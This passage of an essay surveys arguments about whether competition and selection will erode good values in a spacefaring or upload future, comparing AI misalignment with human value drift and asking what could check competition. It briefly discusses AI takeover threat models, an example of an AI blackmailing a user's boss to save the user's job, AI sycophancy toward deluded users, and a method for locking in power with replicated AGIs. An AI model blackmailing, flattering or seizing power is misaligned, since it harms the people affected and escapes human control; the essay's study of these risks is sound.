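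In his reply to Shulman, Hanson accepted much of this. He agreed that a group with a large share of the early frontier could end up with a large share of whatever remained unburnt. But he said the group would first have to compete as aggressively as everyone else, and use an oasis for its own purposes only once the frontier had moved well out of reach. He thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

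Hanson had already moved some way towards Shulman's position in his 2008 account. If colonists far behind the frontier sometimes left a few people or machines at an oasis, their lineage would lose very little speed, so selection against the habit would be weak. Those left behind could then fill the region, turning it, in Hanson's words, from "dead and empty to lively and full". However, he thinks their way of life might be fairly arbitrary, since selection at the frontier would hardly affect it. The Eudaimonians or anyone else could take advantage of this weak selection.

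### How much speed resources can buy

Colonists have a reason to burn resources only if doing so makes them faster. Sandberg considers a civilization that can convert matter entirely into energy. If it builds probes from a fraction f of its matter and uses the rest to power them, they can travel at √(1 − f²) times the speed of light. Building probes from half the matter gives 87% of light speed, a tenth gives 99.5%, and a hundredth gives 99.995%.

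The last step sacrifices nine-tenths of the probes for half a percent more speed. This could still win a race, because the faster probes would arrive five million years earlier at a galaxy a billion light years away. But dust and radiation limit how fast a probe can safely go, and once both sides reach that limit, burning more fuel helps neither. Sandberg concludes that the resources spent on speed would be very small compared with the space that colonists could reach.

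Sandberg's probes also leave less time for selection, because he expects them to cross the gaps between galaxies in a few long jumps. Hanson assumes that no seed can reliably and quickly cross a million light years in one voyage, so his colonists advance through many short hops, and faster types have many chances to pull ahead. His forecast depends heavily on which of them is right, and we cannot settle the question with present technology.

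Two of Sandberg's results are less comforting for the Eudaimonians. If two groups start from the same place and can see each other's plans, the richer one can send a slightly faster probe to every target and take everything, at least until both reach the speed limit. A group that had used much of its resources on living well before the launch might therefore lose the whole race. At the speed limit, groups might also keep sending more probes, each as another chance to win, which could use up any amount of resources.

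A simple contest shows how wasteful this could be. Two groups each own half a galaxy and compete for a second galaxy, which they will divide in proportion to what each spends on probes. Each does best by spending half of what it owns. They then split the new galaxy equally, as they could have done without spending anything, and each ends up with three-quarters of a galaxy instead of a whole one.

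Two groups like these would both gain from a treaty. Carlsmith makes this point in a 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, which distinguishes competitions that hurt everyone from competitions that good values lose. He thinks Alexander's essay on Moloch conflates the two. A Eudaimonian and a paperclipper could reach an agreement because both want resources left over at the end, but neither could reach one with Locusts, who burn resources because they like to.

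### Selection for patience

In 2013 the AI researcher Paul Christiano applied similar reasoning to competition in general. Anyone who cares about the distant future has reason to survive, gather resources and defend them, whatever they plan to use them for. Someone who wants a universe full of happy people would be foolish to start by making people happy while a rival filled the universe with copies of himself. Christiano concluded that "what natural selection selects for is patience" (quoted in Crawford, 2024, *Should we expect the future to be good?*).

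Suppose two investors each earn 5% a year. One reinvests everything, while the other spends two-fifths of the return. After a century, the first has about 130 times the original sum and the second about 19 times. The first investor's total is the same whether he plans to spend it on a hospital or on himself.

If Christiano is right, Bostrom's type B loses to type A because it spends part of its output on living well right away. A third type could want good lives as much as type B does but save up for them first, and so grow as fast as type A.

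History does not look much like this, and Christiano offers two explanations. Animals, including people, rarely work backwards from distant goals, so they evolved more immediate desires that happened to help them multiply. People also cannot pass on their values intact. Children develop their own, and a charitable foundation drifts towards the views of the staff it can hire. Agents that planned ahead and copied their values exactly would have neither problem.

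Christiano was also fairly optimistic about what patient people would want. He guessed that a future shaped by humanity's combined long-term wishes might be ten times worse than one shaped by his own, but probably not a thousand times worse.

Christiano returned to the idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). Suppose humans control 99% of the world's resources and an AI with alien goals controls 1%. If an equally large group of humans could copy any strategy the AI used, humans should keep about 99% of the influence over the long-run future. He says this assumption "isn't really true" but is close enough to be a useful starting point, and he lists eleven ways it could fail.

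One of them is that people also want to live well now. If humans invested only a tenth of their resources in the future and the AI invested everything, the AI's share of influence would rise from 1% to about 9%. Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage, which a majority might reverse by taxing savers. But the advantage is one-time only if people set aside a fund and leave it alone. If they spend part of the returns every year, like the second investor, they keep falling further behind.

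Caring about the world also makes people easier to threaten. If 1% of agents credibly threatened to destroy everything unless they received half, the other 99% could not credibly make the same threat, because they would not want to carry it out.

### Patient fanatics

Crawford breaks Christiano's 2013 argument into three premises and disputes each of them:

1. People who care most about the future will have the most influence over it.
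2. Those people mostly have good values.
3. If people with good values have the most influence, the future will be good.

His main objection to the second premise is that fanatics can be patient too. He models groups with the replicator equation, in which a group's share of the population grows if it spreads faster than average and shrinks if it spreads more slowly. In one example, patient people with good values start as 1% of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5 per period. Fanatics start as 0.2% and spread at 1.8, while everyone else cares only about the short term and spreads at 1.

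Without the fanatics, the patient people with good values would be a majority after ten periods. Instead, their share peaks at just over 20% and falls back to about 1% by the twentieth period, when nearly everyone is a fanatic.

Crawford admits that no fanatical group is likely to spread faster than decent people forever. But he thinks decent people are just as unlikely to always spread faster than every fanatical group, since such movements have often grown quickly in frightening times. Fanatics are also more willing to seize power by force. Decent people may have better judgement and cooperate more easily, and Crawford does not claim to know which advantages will matter more.

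This is a good objection to Christiano's optimism, but it does not refute his claim about selection. The fanatics in the model win partly because they care about the future. The example shows that selecting for patience does not select for any particular use of it. The outcome may then depend on who has the most resources at the start and whose ideas spread most easily.

Crawford disputes the first premise, arguing that patient people with good values may hesitate. They know how much is at stake, how hard it is to foresee the results of drastic action, and how likely they are to change their minds about what is good. People who care only about the short term can act without these doubts and still change the distant future by accident. Crawford's example is Donald Trump's decision to withdraw the United States from the Paris climate agreement.

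Christiano's strategy avoids some of this problem, because people can gather resources before they decide how to use them. Waiting is more dangerous when the first to act gains a permanent advantage, as the first group to claim an empty galaxy would.

Crawford objects to the third premise because even people with good values and complete control could fail. They might build an AI that did not share their values, or make permanent a set of values they would have rejected after more thought. This is a reasonable warning, but people could make these mistakes even without rivals.

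### Values that cannot wait

In *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* (2023), Jim Buhler argues that some values encourage expansion more than others, so the civilizations that control the most space will tend to hold those values. This selection could happen between civilizations or within one. Buhler thinks it would be much stronger within a civilization, because agents there have more time and more opportunities to compete, unless an early lock-in stopped the civilization's values from changing.

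He recognizes that Shulman's reply weakens the thesis, since groups with very different values could all expand first and pursue their other aims later. But in a follow-up essay he argues that people who want to prevent suffering cannot postpone their aim in this way. He compares two groups that value pleasure, only one of which also minds causing suffering. The group that doesn't mind can expand by whatever method is fastest. The other has to consider how much suffering each method would cause, and may have to choose a slower one.

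Buhler gives several reasons why it cannot leave the question until later:

- The fastest way to expand might use workers or simulated minds that suffer. Being kind to others afterwards would not undo that.
- A war with another civilization could cause terrible suffering, so the group would need to prepare to avoid one before they met.
- If a copying error or a hostile takeover corrupted the group's values, the result might be a world full of suffering. The group therefore has more reason to spend time and resources on safeguards.

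People who worry about suffering also tend to doubt that settling space is a good idea, which would put them further behind. Buhler is unsure how strong the overall effect would be. If avoiding cruelty slowed expansion by one part in a trillion, it would hardly matter, but the table above suggests that a 1% slowdown would be ruinous in a long race.

A reader of Buhler's essay, borrowing an argument from the physicist David Deutsch, objected that a civilization needs tolerance and openness to criticism to keep making discoveries. A society with these habits might also come to care about suffering. This could help decent societies while technology is still advancing, but it would help less in the race Hanson describes, where technology has stopped improving and everyone has much the same machines.

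Carlsmith finds the same weakness in other values. Someone who refuses to lie or steal cannot win by fraud and become honest afterward. People who want to protect fragile biological humans have to defend them throughout the race, a vulnerability their rivals lack. Agents that do not care what their descendants value also don't have to devote resources to preventing value drift. Christiano had similarly conceded that unscrupulous rivals could pull ahead of people with strong scruples about how they acquire resources, unless the majority agreed to stop them.

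Most values that can wait are aims for how the world should eventually be. Someone who wants a galaxy full of music or happy families can create it after the race, as long as the instructions survive. Even a wish for conscious life could wait, because unconscious probes could carry the plans for conscious minds. Stars keep burning and some resources disappear during the delay, but a rival who wants paperclips faces the same loss.

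People cannot put off respecting limits on how they treat others until the race is over, because those limits apply during the race too. They also cannot postpone their own happiness forever. A person who hopes to enjoy life before dying gains nothing from a promise that someone else will enjoy it in ten billion years. Leisure and consciousness can wait if the goal is for the universe to contain them eventually, but not if the goal is for the people in the race to have them.

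Carlsmith's distinction between workers and the values they serve makes some delay easier to accept. A parent can hire a guard to protect a child without wanting the child to live like a guard. Similarly, people could have machines compete for them and keep their own lives out of the race. This protects the people who own the machines, but if the machines can suffer, Buhler's problem remains.

### When the race has no finish

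These arguments help much less in the upload economy that Bostrom fears. The Eudaimonians can stop racing when they reach the last available galaxy, but uploads competing for hardware on one planet have no such endpoint, because someone can always make another copy and bid for the same machines. An upload that postpones leisure until the competition ends may therefore never have any.

Saving could let some of them stop working. Suppose an upload pays $100 a year for hardware, earns $101 and invests the extra dollar at 5%. After about 95 years, its investment income would cover the $100. But in a Malthusian condition its wage would be close to $100, leaving nothing to save. It could then stop working only if it had saved enough before wages fell, and rising hardware prices could make even those savings inadequate.

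The delay is also riskier for uploads. A Eudaimonian seed has no reason to delete the instruction it carries, which takes up almost no space. An upload that longs for a holiday may delete the longing, as Alexander's upload deleted its love of music, and then have no reason to take the holiday when it finally could.

Ordinary humans are even worse off, because they cannot copy their values into their children. A couple might give up all their leisure to leave a fortune to their great-grandchildren, who could use it to work even harder instead of having more leisure.

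## Whether the argument condemns other people as well as AI

People who accept the parity objection already distrust the values of their great-grandchildren. The same reasoning may give them grounds to distrust their neighbours, whose values also differ from theirs. Carlsmith works through the implications of this reasoning in *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024). "Atheism" in his title means refusing to trust that anything outside one's own control will turn out well. Yudkowsky has this attitude towards machines but still trusts humans to some extent, and Carlsmith asks what justifies the exception.

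### From machines to one's later self

The argument has seven steps:

1. Unless civilization collapses or people coordinate to prevent it, some very powerful agent will eventually push the whole reachable universe towards what it values.
2. Value is fragile under that much pressure. A future optimized for slightly wrong values is worth about as much as a random arrangement of matter.
3. Nothing in the case for step 2 applies only to machines.
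4. People's values differ, and the differences may survive any amount of reflection.
5. Each person should therefore expect a future optimized by almost anyone else to be nearly worthless. Most people are paperclippers relative to each other.
6. A person's own values also change for reasons that have nothing to do with reasoning, such as falling in love or a bout of indigestion. Her later self is therefore a danger too.
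7. The only safe ruler of the universe is oneself, at this very moment.

Carlsmith explores this conclusion without endorsing it. He thinks a great many people, if they controlled the future, would make it far better than one full of paperclips, and he considers several of the steps doubtful. But he says that anyone who uses steps 1 and 2 to argue that AI is dangerous needs a reason to stop before step 7.

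People often disagree about what would ruin the future. Yudkowsky's examples of ruined futures include endless repetition of one perfect experience and people living inside machines that simulate a pleasant life. Carlsmith has friends who would welcome such futures. If they still felt that way after reflection, they would be paperclippers by Yudkowsky's standard.

### Why values that agree can come apart

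Step 2 relies on the statistical idea that two measures can agree in ordinary cases and diverge at the extremes. Carlsmith's main example compares classical utilitarians, who want the greatest possible surplus of happiness over suffering, with negative utilitarians, who want only to reduce suffering. In ordinary life, both would often support the same causes, such as better pain relief. With unlimited power, the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while the negative utilitarians would prefer it empty.

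Carlsmith borrows Alexander's comparison of moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco area. It makes no difference which line a passenger takes between Balboa Park and West Oakland. After that, one train goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, at opposite ends of the map.

Ordinary correlation does not produce such a drastic split. Suppose two people's ratings of possible futures follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.9. The first person's favorite out of a million futures will be about 4.9 standard deviations above average on her ratings and, on average, about 4.4 above average on the second person's. He loses about a tenth of what he would have gained from his own favorite. Step 2 therefore requires the correlation to break down among extreme futures. It might, because people formed their values in a world that contained nothing like those futures.

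Small disagreements are also harmless if they stay small everywhere. Suppose a man and a woman each score every future from 0 to 100, and their scores never differ by more than one point. Her favourite future is then at most two points worse than his favourite by his scores, because she might score hers one point higher than he does and his one point lower. The danger comes from people who agree about every familiar situation but disagree sharply about unfamiliar ones. The two kinds of utilitarian do this, but nobody knows how many other people would.

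The amount of power matters too. *Weak vs Quantitative Extinction-level Goodhart's Law* distinguishes two claims that people often treat as one. The weaker claim is that every slightly wrong goal becomes dangerous at some level of optimization, and the stronger is that a single level is dangerous for all of them. If only the weaker claim is true, two people with similar values might need far more power than anyone will ever have before their ideal futures diverged.

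Carlsmith also cites Katja Grace's reply that human faces are fragile in the same sense as human values. A face without a nose hardly looks human, but programs that learn to draw faces almost never leave out the nose. Similarly, a child is unlikely to inherit every human value except boredom. Grace's point is reassuring about random errors but much less so about selection, which could remove exactly the values that slow people down.

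### Whether people would agree after enough thought

Step 5 does not follow if reflection would lead people to the same values. Carlsmith says nobody has properly defended the hope that it would. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, examines this possibility at length and finds it unlikely.

People agree that health, wealth and freedom are valuable, but Forethought points out that these things are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement may end once everyone has plenty of them. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want can both support curing diseases. With much greater power, the first person might create a state of bliss in which nobody has any wishes left to satisfy.

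Social pressure explains some of the agreement. The US government pressed the Mormon Church for years to give up polygamy, and in 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their values may diverge much more as they do more of it. Two people who start at the same spot will still be close together after each walks ten metres in any direction, but they may be very far apart after 100 miles. Future people could diverge even more by editing their minds or taking advice from AI systems with different personalities.

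Even substantial convergence might not be enough. Suppose two people become classical utilitarians. They still have to agree about what happiness is, which experiences are best, and which physical structures produce those experiences most efficiently. If each wants to fill the universe with a slightly different kind of bliss, each may regard most of the other's universe as wasted.

Even if there were a moral truth that anyone could discover, it might not draw people together. Forethought expects such a truth to seem alien to most people, who might accept it without acting on it or avoid learning it at all. Many people would not want to follow their own reflections wherever they led. For example, someone buying a birthday present for a partner might suspect that, after centuries of thought, they would see no reason to favour their partner over a stranger, but they would probably still buy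 the present.

Forethought concludes that it is more likely that almost nobody converges on the same values, or that many kinds of mind do, than that humans converge only with each other. Shared human nature seems too weak to lead everyone to exactly the same values, and anything strong enough to do that, such as overwhelmingly good arguments, would probably also persuade many AIs and aliens. This makes it harder to justify fearing AI while trusting people.

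This conclusion depends on Forethought's assumption that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. If a wide range would do, human nature might be enough to bring people within it, while AIs could still fall outside it. Disagreement can also be partial. Descendants who kept music and friendship but ignored animal suffering would have lost something important, but not everything.

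If nobody converged, step 7 would seem to recommend seizing as much power as possible. Forethought uses rough arithmetic to reject this advice. Suppose a person holds a billionth of the world's power and increases it a hundredfold. If nobody converges, this might improve the future by about a millionth of what she could achieve with total control. If many minds do converge, and the future would have a tenth of its possible value if humanity survived, she could do as much good by raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000. Forethought thinks one person could achieve more than that. These figures are guesses, but they show that distrusting everyone else's values does not by itself justify seeking personal power.

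### Caring about what others want

People with different values might not be dangerous to each other if their values include some concern for what other people want. Suppose Ann wants, among other things, for Bob to get what he wants. Her ideal future then changes with his, however odd his wishes become, so the two futures need not diverge at the extremes.

In a companion essay, Carlsmith calls this quality niceness. He recalls an interview in which Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer that belongs to very slow aliens. The aliens run something like factory farms, and Fridman wants their society to change. The two eventually agreed that Fridman would not slaughter all the aliens to escape, even though he could. He would give some weight to their wish to stay alive.

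Not every human value system has this feature. As Carlsmith points out, a strict utilitarian with enough power would have reason to replace human bodies with something that produced pleasure more efficiently. Niceness also cannot mean giving everyone whatever they want, because some people enjoy cruelty.

Most living people care about others, which is a good reason not to regard them as paperclippers. We have less reason to trust their distant descendants, because selection among uploads could narrow that concern to an upload's own copies. Ann's concern for Bob would not protect him from successors of hers who did not inherit it.

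### A share large enough for everyone

Values can also conflict without much loss if most people would be content with a modest share of the available resources. If everyone wants plenty of good food and there is enough for all, it does not matter that each person cares only about their own meals.

Forethought applies this to the whole universe. Most people might want a world of health, freedom and friendship, while a small group wants as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the small group every other galaxy, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. When groups want to use the same resources for different goals, they could sometimes pursue those goals together. People who value pleasure and people who value wisdom might agree to create a society that was both very happy and very wise.

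Bargaining works badly for wants that have no limit. Someone who thinks twice as many happy lives are twice as good will always want another galaxy, and so will someone who collects galaxies. If each wants to use all the matter they can get for their own purpose, they have little to trade. Similar values can even make a bargain harder. Two people who want to devote everything to worshipping different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer someone who mainly wants to preserve forests.

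Billionaires' giving today offers little reason to expect that rich people will run out of selfish wants and spend the rest of their money on others. By Forethought's figures, billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6% of that return. Future technology would also give them more to buy for themselves, such as extra centuries of life or thousands of happy copies of themselves.

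Forethought's rough guess is also that if one person in 1,000 had altruistic preferences, altruists might make up one in 100 of the people with unlimited wants. These altruists would not all agree about what was good.

Threats of the kind Christiano described could do more damage than failed bargains. If bad things can outweigh good ones, carrying out even a small share of such threats could cancel most of the value of an otherwise excellent future.

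The philosopher William MacAskill, who co-wrote the essay, once estimated that if humanity survives, the future would on average achieve less than 1% of its possible value. These arguments raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%. This is only a personal judgement, but it gives some idea of how much trade can help. He thinks compromise could make the future several times better, but he still expects it to fall at least 90% short of its possible value.

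### Limits on everyone's power

The remaining reply denies step 1. Carlsmith notes that people have always lived together without identical values. They have relied partly on a balance of power, so they have not had to find out what their neighbours would do with total power. If nobody has that power, a neighbour's slightly different idea of happiness is no cause for alarm.

These limits make people less frightening to each other, but they would do the same for a misaligned AI if they held it back too. Limits alone are also not enough to secure a good future. Carlsmith imagines a future shared among AIs that each want something different, such as staples or drawing pins. None of them would be a dictator, but the future could still be almost worthless to people.

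Limits on individuals also do nothing to stop values from drifting through selection. In Bostrom's upload economy, the damage comes from millions of weak agents outcompeting each other, so no single agent has to be powerful. Forethought accepts that this kind of process could spoil the future even if nearly everyone had the same moral views. Reflection and trade can help only if people still have enough control to act on what they decide.

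Someone who rejects steps 5 to 7 for any of these reasons can therefore still fear unchecked human evolution. Our neighbours grew up in much the same world as us and can be bargained with, and they are safe because they care about others and have wants that can be satisfied. Descendants a thousand generations away may have lost both of those traits.

### What still separates AI from human drift

A person can accept the parity objection and still worry more about AI. One reason is speed, though Hanson dismissed it because he saw no reason to care about clock time. Slow change leaves time for correction. Parents who dislike how a society is changing have decades to argue, vote and found schools, but they might have only weeks to respond to a machine that was rewriting itself. This concern applies to any fast mind, including uploads, which could change as quickly as AI even though they began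 as people.

Another difference is that an AI might kill people alive now. In the same companion essay, Carlsmith imagines a group of humans who love paperclips. They are kind, honest and law-abiding, and they fill their garages with paperclips bought with their own money. Over time they become so numerous and so rich that most of the universe's resources will go into paperclips. Everyone else keeps a safe and very generous space to live as they like.

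Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but not anything like murder. We may use force against someone who is trying to kill us, but not against neighbours merely because they are doing better than us and have a dull hobby. So two futures could be equally empty of value without justifying the same measures to prevent them. A government may shut down an AI that is about to attack its citizens, but it may not forbid the Hutterites to have children just because it dislikes what their descendants would value.

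Yudkowsky and Soares have both fears. On their book's website, they answer the question *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* by saying that most people do not want a rogue superintelligence to kill them and their families. They add that their own values are broad, and that it would be a tragedy if AIs failed to fulfil them.

Human drift might not be peaceful either. Uploads might buy or seize the land and energy that biological people need. But most cultural drift affects people who have not yet been born, and it can happen without anyone dying early.

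The distance between starting points also matters. Humans have similar bodies, brains and childhoods, while an AI has none of these. But it learns from an enormous amount of human writing, and developers train it to behave well. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* argues that future AIs will probably live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would. Today's models are already more patient, honest and selfless than people.

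The same essay gives a reason why this average may mislead. We know roughly how good and how bad people can be, but we are much less certain about AIs, and an agent that seizes power is likely to be worse than average for its kind. Suppose people score 50 for niceness, with a standard deviation of 5, and AIs score 60, with a standard deviation of 25. If both follow a bell curve and only the worst 5% of each group would try to take over, those people would average about 40 and those AIs about 8. These invented numbers illustrate how AIs could be nicer on average and still be more dangerous when something goes wrong.

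This advantage of humans would shrink with time. The values of people alive today fall within a fairly narrow range, but a thousand generations of drift could move their descendants' values far outside it.

### Whether evolution makes people the greater danger

Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that people should worry less about AI because it did not evolve. Living things have to keep finding food, repairing themselves and avoiding danger. Those that failed died out, and the survivors inherited drives to stay alive, gather resources and beat their rivals. He traces wars and coups to the same instinct for dominance that produces pecking orders among animals.

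An AI has no such history. If the electricity fails, it stops, and Heylighen says it would do nothing to restore the supply. Developers and customers select AI systems for being useful, and he thinks this makes the systems submissive, to the point of flattering people who hold dangerous delusions. He also denies that a highly intelligent AI could have just any goal. A language model learns human values along with human knowledge, so he expects that one designing a paperclip factory would never suggest human flesh as a raw material.

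If he is right, the parity objection is backwards, because creatures with evolved brains are the most likely to seize power. But his account fits a chatbot that answers one question at a time better than an AI that works towards a goal for days. Forethought expects future systems to receive much more training for economically valuable work and proportionally less for being helpful, honest and harmless, which could make them less nice.

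One of Heylighen's examples also counts against him. He says an AI trying to save its user's job might look for evidence it could use to blackmail the user's boss. He trusts safety training to prevent this. But an AI that did this would be harming someone as a means to an end without having any instinct for dominance.

AI systems could still acquire the drives that Heylighen says they lack if they came to spread mainly by outcompeting each other. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, whose work Heylighen cites in support, writes in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that natural selection reliably produces selfish creatures and works just as well in software as in living things. Dog breeders can produce gentle animals because they decide which dogs have puppies, but *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* predicts that competition will weaken AI developers' safety measures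 until selection determines which designs survive. Uploads would have those drives from the start, because they would be copies of brains that natural selection had shaped.

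## Whether competition can be checked, and at what price

Selection among people, uploads or AI systems will continue unless something checks it. Assadi asks what could check it and how likely that is. The worry is an evolutionary future, in which competition pushes the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen.

An evolutionary future could turn out well, because people can stumble into something better than they would have picked. A future can also include competition without being evolutionary. People set up elections and regulated markets on purpose, so their results are partly chosen. A compromise also counts as chosen. If three great powers divided up the future and each got a third of what it wanted, none would be satisfied, but they would have agreed to the result.

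### How farming spread

Twelve thousand years ago, nearly everyone lived by hunting and gathering, and today hardly anyone does. Assadi thinks farming took over mainly through competition for territory.

Suppose a valley can feed 100 hunter-gatherers or 1,000 farmers, and a fifth of either group can fight. The farmers have 200 fighters and the hunter-gatherers have 20. Even if poor food and disease make each farmer only half as good in a fight, the farmers are still five times as strong as a group. A way of life can therefore spread even though it makes people less healthy.

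Assadi cites research that found more malnutrition and disease among early farmers, and a 1991 genetic study that suggests farming spread through Europe partly because farmers themselves moved. But Assadi calls competition only a plausible interpretation of the genetic evidence, and some hunter-gatherers may have taken up farming by choice. Bones are also an imperfect record of health, since someone who died quickly of an infection may leave a healthier-looking skeleton than someone who lived with one for years.

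The writer Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it was not a mistake, because nobody made the decision. Although a band could decide to plant a field, no one could decide whether the whole world should farm.

Writing online, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel extends the point to most of history. Nobody decided that states would grow, that slavery would become common or that the modern world would replace the agricultural one. He concludes that humanity has never really controlled its future, so it is unclear what people mean when they worry that AI will make us lose control of it.

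Garfinkel doubts, however, that changing values drove these events. He thinks new technology and economic conditions came first and values adjusted afterwards. People did not start farming because they had come to approve of inequality or disease. A reader objected that vegetarianism has been far more common in India than in southern China for centuries, although the two have fairly similar climates and crops. Garfinkel accepted that such differences can last and matter a great deal, but he still thinks technology explains more over thousands of years. If he is right, farming is good evidence that competition can change how people live without their consent, but weaker evidence that it can replace their deepest values.

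Farming also shows why an unchosen future can be hard to judge. It eventually led to hospitals and near-universal literacy, and few people now would undo it. But we are the descendants of the winners, so Carlsmith's warning about asking people to judge the process that created them applies to us too.

### Why recent freedom may mislead

Modern countries keep many practices that seem to put them at a disadvantage, and some constitutions and religions have lasted for centuries because of choices their founders made. This suggests that competition constrains people less than it once did. Assadi gives two reasons why this change may be temporary.

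People today are unusually rich, and the Malthusian condition could return once economic growth reaches its limits. Falling birth rates make this look remote for biological humans, so the argument is much stronger for a world of uploads.

The other is the speed of technological change, which gives selection little time to work. The complaint that generals always fight the last war makes sense only when wars change from one generation to the next. If technology stopped changing, generals who copied the last winner would usually be right.

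Competition could also do lasting damage before technology matures. If competition changes what people want, a later generation might gain full control of the future and use it to choose something their ancestors would have hated.

### What could stop an evolutionary future

Assadi identifies three conditions that could each, in principle, prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among separate powers, or a strong advantage for defence.

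A world government could ban a harmful practice everywhere, so nobody would gain by adopting it. No state has ever ruled the whole world, but one might form gradually if international agencies gained the power to enforce their decisions, or it might come from a movement that does not exist yet. Someone in the year 600 guessing which power would later rule the Middle East and North Africa would have considered Persia and Byzantium, but not Islam.

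Conquest is another possibility. During the Industrial Revolution, Britain's share of the world economy rose from about 1% to 15%. Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country that starts with 15% to about 95%. That seems too high. Britain's economy grew about 17-fold relative to the rest of the world's, and the same relative growth would take a country from 15% to about 76%. This might still be enough to dominate the world, unless poorer countries could protect themselves with nuclear weapons.

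Separate powers can coordinate without a ruler. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey were at risk of overfishing their waters. They limited the number of licences, divided the sea into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat then moved along one spot every day, so everyone got a turn at the good ones, and the fishers enforced the rules themselves. Countries have also worked together to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

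Agreements are harder when the parties are rivals. Suppose two countries dispute ten provinces and agree that the stronger one has a 60% chance of winning a war. They could avoid the war by giving the stronger country six provinces. But those six might make it strong enough to demand the other four, and nothing would stop it. To prevent this, each country could leave a large deposit with a third party, which it would forfeit if it broke the agreement. They might also jointly build machines to enforce the agreement.

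Machines of that kind would create their own problem of trust. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write nuclear warhead inspection software that looked harmless but secretly cheated. The winning program accepted objects that contained very little nuclear material, so a country could have claimed credit for dismantling fake warheads while keeping real ones. Some writers expect advanced AI systems to avoid this problem by showing each other their code. Assadi doubts this, because a large neural network may be almost as hard to read as a brain.

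The remaining condition is that defence becomes much easier than attack, so that people who live slowly could ignore faster neighbours. The Andaman Islanders kept their way of life for thousands of years partly because farmers could not reach them. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from each other, which would protect the inhabitants of each group from the others.

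Nobody knows whether defence will have the advantage before then. Carlsmith is surprised by how many people tell him they are confident that it will in space. A reader of his talk put the chance at perhaps 80%, and inferred that free competition with agents that burn resources for their own sake would lose about 20% of the future's value. That estimate treats strong defence as complete protection, but defence would not protect unclaimed space.

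### A lower bound

If an evolutionary future is certain whenever all three conditions are missing, its probability is at least the probability that they are all missing. Assadi calculates this by multiplying three numbers:

1. The chance that there is no world government.
2. The chance that strong coordination also fails, given that there is no world government.
3. The chance that defence has no strong advantage, given that there is neither a world government nor strong coordination.

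With invented figures of 60%, 60% and 70%, the result is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.252, or about 25%. This is a minimum because a world government might form but fail to control competition, or might collapse after a few centuries.

The second figure is a conditional probability, so it depends on why no world government forms. If the reason is that the great powers distrust each other, that distrust will probably undermine their treaties too. Raising the second figure from 60% to 80% to account for this brings the result to about 34%.

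The calculation also depends on the assumption that competition always wins if nothing on the list stops it. Assadi offers this as a view someone might hold and does not prove it. If competition had only a 50% chance of winning in that case, the 25% would fall to about 13%. The figure also leaves out the possibility that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first. A 20% chance of that would reduce the original 25% to about 20%.

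Assadi defends no particular figure and argues only that dismissing the danger requires confident beliefs. They need not be extreme, since someone who gave each condition an 80% chance, even if the previous ones had failed, would get a lower bound of just 0.8%. But it is hard to see what would justify 80% for strong defence after both government and diplomacy had failed.

### When an unchosen future is a catastrophe

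Assadi takes the term "value erosion" from Allan Dafoe, an AI governance researcher now at Google DeepMind. Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, starts from the familiar worry that companies racing to build AI will neglect safety. He points out that the same pressure applies to anything people value that makes them less competitive. He suggests that global economic competition may already be eroding privacy and relative equality. He fears that, in the long run, the countries, companies or AI systems that spread most might make bad values permanent.

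An evolutionary future counts as value erosion only if it permanently falls far short of what humanity could have achieved. Such a future could still contain many good lives. Assadi finds such a shortfall plausible because the best possible future may be many times better than a merely good one, and because there is no reason to expect the most competitive way of life to be the best.

Carlsmith examines in more detail what intense competition might leave behind. The winners would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would probably be very intelligent and keep learning. If every sophisticated mind is conscious, they would be conscious too. They might also form a changing ecosystem instead of filling the galaxy with copies of one design. Carlsmith compares this future to nature today, which some people find wonderful and others find horrifying. He still thinks a terrible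 result is likely enough that we should not simply let competition run.

Assadi measures how preventable value erosion is by how much the best realistic effort would reduce its probability. If that effort could reduce the probability from 25% to 24%, the gain would be one percentage point. People who fear value erosion because they think competition overrides human choices should also doubt that their own choices will do much to prevent it.

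That doubt is weaker if the coming decades are unusual. Garfinkel suggests that humanity may have a rare chance to coordinate and settle some things permanently, though missing it would be a loss only if the people in charge would have chosen something better than the default. A reader of his post added that AI may offer the first and last such chance.

### Tyranny without end

A singleton is the most direct way to stop competition, and also the most dangerous. Bostrom accepted that it might be a permanent tyranny, and the economist Bryan Caplan has explained why a worldwide tyranny could be unusually stable. People under it would have no freer country to compare it with or escape to. Its rulers could let the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone, so they could simply avoid all change.

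AI could remove the other things that bring tyrannies down. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that an army of loyal machines would never refuse orders or change sides, whereas a dictator's human supporters can. Some of the same technology could also protect people. For example, AI surveillance that finds dissidents could also find terrorists making a biological weapon or officers planning a coup.

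Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how a dominant power could make a constitution last indefinitely:

1. Train an AGI to understand the constitution and to make enforcing it its goal.
2. Give it the means to do so, for example by building every military and police robot to obey the constitution.
3. Store copies of the AGI in many places so that no accident or attack can destroy them all.
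4. Regularly reload the original version and have it check that later versions have not drifted.

It would be as if American judges could still ask James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what they had meant. The method would work equally well whether the constitution protected leisure and consciousness or a dictator.

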